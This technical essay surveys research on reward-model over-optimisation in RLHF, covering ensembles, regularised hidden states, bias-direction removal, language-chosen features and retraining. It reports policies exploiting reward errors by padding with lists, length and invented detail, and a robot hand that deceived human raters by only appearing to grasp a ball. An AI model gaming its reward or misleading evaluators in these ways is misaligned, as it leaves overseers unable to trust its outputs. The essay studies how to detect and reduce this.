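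The best evidence comes from Eisenstein and colleagues, who trained five versions of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which also determined the sample of text each version learned from. They then made five reward models from each version. The 25 reward models of a given size had almost the same accuracy on held-out data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points.

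Reward models from different pretraining runs agreed less when they had to select responses. Given 16 candidates, two such models picked different winners more than half the time. When one reward model picked a response, others from the same pretraining run also overrated it, while those from other runs scored it much lower. Larger models showed the same gap. Reinforcement learning reduced agreement further, especially with a weak KL penalty.

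All 25 reward models for a task learned from the same labelled data, so the extra disagreement between pretraining runs must come from what the backbones learned during pretraining. This is indirect evidence that the embedding's meaning shifted, since the experiment compared scores and not embeddings.

They also found that lists appeared in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the helpful dialogue data, but in roughly half of the responses after optimisation. Unlike length, which was slightly correlated with people's choices, lists were not correlated with them, so the reward for lists must have come from how the reward models generalised beyond the data.

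### Regularising the hidden states

If training on comparisons damages the embedding, one can train it to remain useful for something else at the same time. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the language model's original output layer next to the new reward head. Both read the same hidden states, and training minimises

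(1 − α) · (comparison loss) + α · (text loss)

In the version that worked best, the text loss falls when the preferred response becomes more probable. This forces the backbone to keep the information needed to write good responses, and reduces the damage that a randomly initialised reward head can do to it. The table gives the accuracy of reward models built on a 2-billion-parameter language model and trained on 400,000 comparisons. HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench contain prompts and responses unlike the training data.

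| Reward model | Same kind as in training | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen backbone | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| Ordinary training | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| Three-model ensemble | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| Regularised | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

The gain was largest on unfamiliar data, as expected if the method protects the embedding. With only 40,000 comparisons, the regularised model still scored 78.7% on HHH-Alignment, while the ordinarily trained model fell to 70.3%. The model with the frozen backbone did worst throughout, even though it had a non-linear head, so the original embedding lacked something people care about, or at least did not encode it in a form the head could easily use.

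Yang and colleagues then optimised against the scores. In best-of-n sampling with up to 405 responses, those chosen with the regularised 7-billion-parameter reward model reached a gold score of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary one. In reinforcement learning, the gold score began to fall early under ordinary reward models, but under regularised ones it rose along with the score being optimised. The advantage remained when the researchers reversed a quarter of the training labels.

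As in Gao and colleagues' work, the gold score came from another reward model. This one was built on Mistral 7B, as was the larger of the two reward models under test, so errors that both inherited from Mistral would not show up. Yang and colleagues also tested no models above 10 billion parameters. The text loss preserves what the language model already represents, but it doesn't ensure that the embedding of an unfamiliar response still means the same thing, and it doesn't add distinctions that the language model never learned.

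### Ensembles

Combining the scores of several reward models could offset their individual errors, provided that the errors differ. One can take the average or median score, or subtract a penalty for disagreement between the scores.

Comparisons don't fix the zero point of a reward model's scores for each prompt, which causes a problem when taking the minimum across models. If one model scores two responses 3 and 4, and another scores them −10 and −12, the minimum is always the second model's score, so the first has no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a small penalty to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

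One study compared ensembles of five reward models from different pretraining runs with ensembles of five from the same run. In a summarisation task with 3-billion-parameter reward models, the response selected by best-of-n beat the starting model's response 90% of the time with different runs, 87.3% with the same run, and 85.3% with a single reward model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it could share the errors it was meant to find. A separate language model that had never seen those preferences also favoured ensembles, but it detected more reward hacking in the policies trained by reinforcement learning.

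Ensemble members that share a pretrained backbone make similar errors because they start from the same representation of text. Linear heads on one frozen backbone are the extreme case, since none can distinguish two responses with the same embedding. They can flag an unfamiliar text only if its embedding is also unfamiliar. Eisenstein and colleagues make the same criticism of Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic policies, which account for the limited number of comparisons but not for faults in the pretrained representation.

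*UMM-RM* cites a comparison of two lightweight ensemble designs, one with several linear heads and the other with LoRA, which trains small additions to the backbone's weight matrices. The LoRA ensembles were more effective against reward hacking, which makes sense because each member has a slightly different φ.

Separate pretraining works best but takes the most compute, and it still didn't prevent the lists, the doubled length or the missing numbers. All five members of the ensemble gave higher scores to responses with these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation moves responses so far from the training data that every reward model extrapolates in the same wrong direction, so the members agree even though their scores are wrong.

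### Removing a bias direction

If we know which attribute the policy is exploiting, we can take its direction out of w. In the example with quality and length, changing the weights from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.7, 0) removes the incentive to write longer responses. Liu and colleagues' edits had much the same effect on real policies.

Such an edit covers only qualities that somebody has named and measured, and a policy can still exploit others. It also can't separate good and bad forms of a quality if they share a direction, as justified and unjustified agreement may. For methods without a separate reward model, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that adding a length correction to training changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence, but did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Smaller models relied more on length than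 larger ones. Length seems to have been only one of several things the policies exploited.

### Choosing relevant features with language

Demonstrations show what somebody did but not which parts of the situation mattered to them. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) gets this missing information from a one-sentence instruction. A robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person, in a scene described by 19 numbers. Given an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", the language model GPT-4o marks each number as relevant or irrelevant. Training then adds random noise to one irrelevant number at a time and penalises any resulting change in the reward.

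The reward is a network with several layers, but the penalty is easiest to understand for a linear reward. Adding noise ε to feature j changes the reward by wⱼε. If the noise is uniform between 0 and 1, the average penalty is half the sum of the absolute weights on the irrelevant features. The penalty therefore pushes only those weights towards zero, even if larger weights would fit the demonstrations just as well.

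The method needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than a baseline that used the instruction only as an input. When a real robot chose the highest-scoring path from a fixed set, it lost 45% less true reward with this method than with the baseline, or 59% less if the marks were perfect. Setting the numbers marked irrelevant to zero worked much worse when GPT-4o had made mistakes, because it deleted useful information completely.

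The accuracy of the marks depends on how clear the instructions are. For vague instructions such as "Stay away", only 53% of the numbers marked as relevant were actually relevant. This rose to 71% when a language model was asked to clarify the instruction by comparing the demonstration with the shortest path, but 12% of the relevant numbers were then left unmarked.

The idea would be hard to transfer to a language model's embedding, because GPT-4o can judge whether a laptop's position matters but not whether an unnamed entry of an embedding does. The embedding would first need named directions, and those names may be wrong. Choosing from a fixed set of paths is also much weaker optimisation than reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't show that the masks would still work if reinforcement learning led a policy to exploit errors in the reward.

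### Retraining on the policy's own outputs

A more direct remedy is to collect new comparisons of the policy's current outputs and retrain the reward model. Gao and colleagues use their formula to estimate that splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by b · d · log k. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and d = 7.4, the final gold score is about zero with one round and about 5.1 with four.

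This is a derivation, not a measurement. It assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and it cannot hold if the rounds become very short. The benefit is also limited to the downturn in the curve, and the errors that only flatten the line remain.

New comparisons repair w by covering directions that the old ones missed, but they may not repair φ. In the earlier example, the embedding could not distinguish accurate from invented detail, and the fitted weight on detail was 0.85. If the policy has since learned to invent 90% of its detail, the more detailed response wins 0.9 · 50% + 0.1 · 90% = 54% of new comparisons, and the refitted weight falls to 0.16. The reward then gives the policy little incentive to invent detail, but also little incentive to provide accurate detail, whose correct weight is 2.20. Retraining makes the problem less severe, but only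 a better embedding would solve it.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory, too, new weights alone are not enough. They show that repeated updates can guarantee improvement if each new objective contains the attributes that the person currently values most relative to the resources they require. The robot must also not waste resources or change the world too much between updates. If it might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately. Holding constant the attributes left out of the objective would help further, but somebody would need to know what they are.

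### Telling a bad w from a bad φ

The two kinds of failure need different repairs, and an experiment can distinguish them. The experiment is to collect comparisons of the optimised policy's responses, refit the head on half of them with the backbone frozen, and test it on the other half. If the refitted head ranks the new responses well without losing accuracy on the old ones, the embedding contained the necessary information and w was wrong. If only retraining the backbone helps, the fault was in φ. The result can be ambiguous if there are too few new comparisons to fit thousands of weights.

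Sometimes the error comes from the human comparisons rather than the reward model. Gao and colleagues point to an experiment in which a robot hand learned to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. The people comparing the videos were fooled, so a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would also have rewarded the trick. More comparisons by the same people from the same camera angle would make the problem worse.

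### How much depends on the linear head

Most of the evidence applies to learned rewards in general. Tien et al. and Hwang et al. used multilayer networks, direct preference optimisation has no reward head, and the theorems about missing attributes do not assume linearity. The results specific to linear heads are the straight line for normally distributed features, the exact removal of a direction, and the fact that comparing several heads cannot reveal a fault in the embedding they share.

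Few results compare a linear head with an alternative. Yang and colleagues tested linear and non-linear heads on their regularised hidden states. With a 7-billion-parameter backbone and 400,000 training comparisons, the linear head scored 79.5% on RewardBench and the non-linear head scored 77.6%. With 40,000 comparisons, they scored 78.3% and 78.4%. With a 2-billion-parameter backbone, the linear head was ahead by 0.7 points on the larger dataset and 2.7 points on the smaller one. A more flexible head therefore has no clear advantage, at least for ranking existing responses.

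Razin and colleagues also found that linear heads separate preferred from rejected responses by a wider margin than implicit reward models do, relative to the spread of their scores. They cite earlier work showing that a wide margin helps reinforcement learning. It presumably speeds up training towards whatever the score rewards, including responses it wrongly scores highly.
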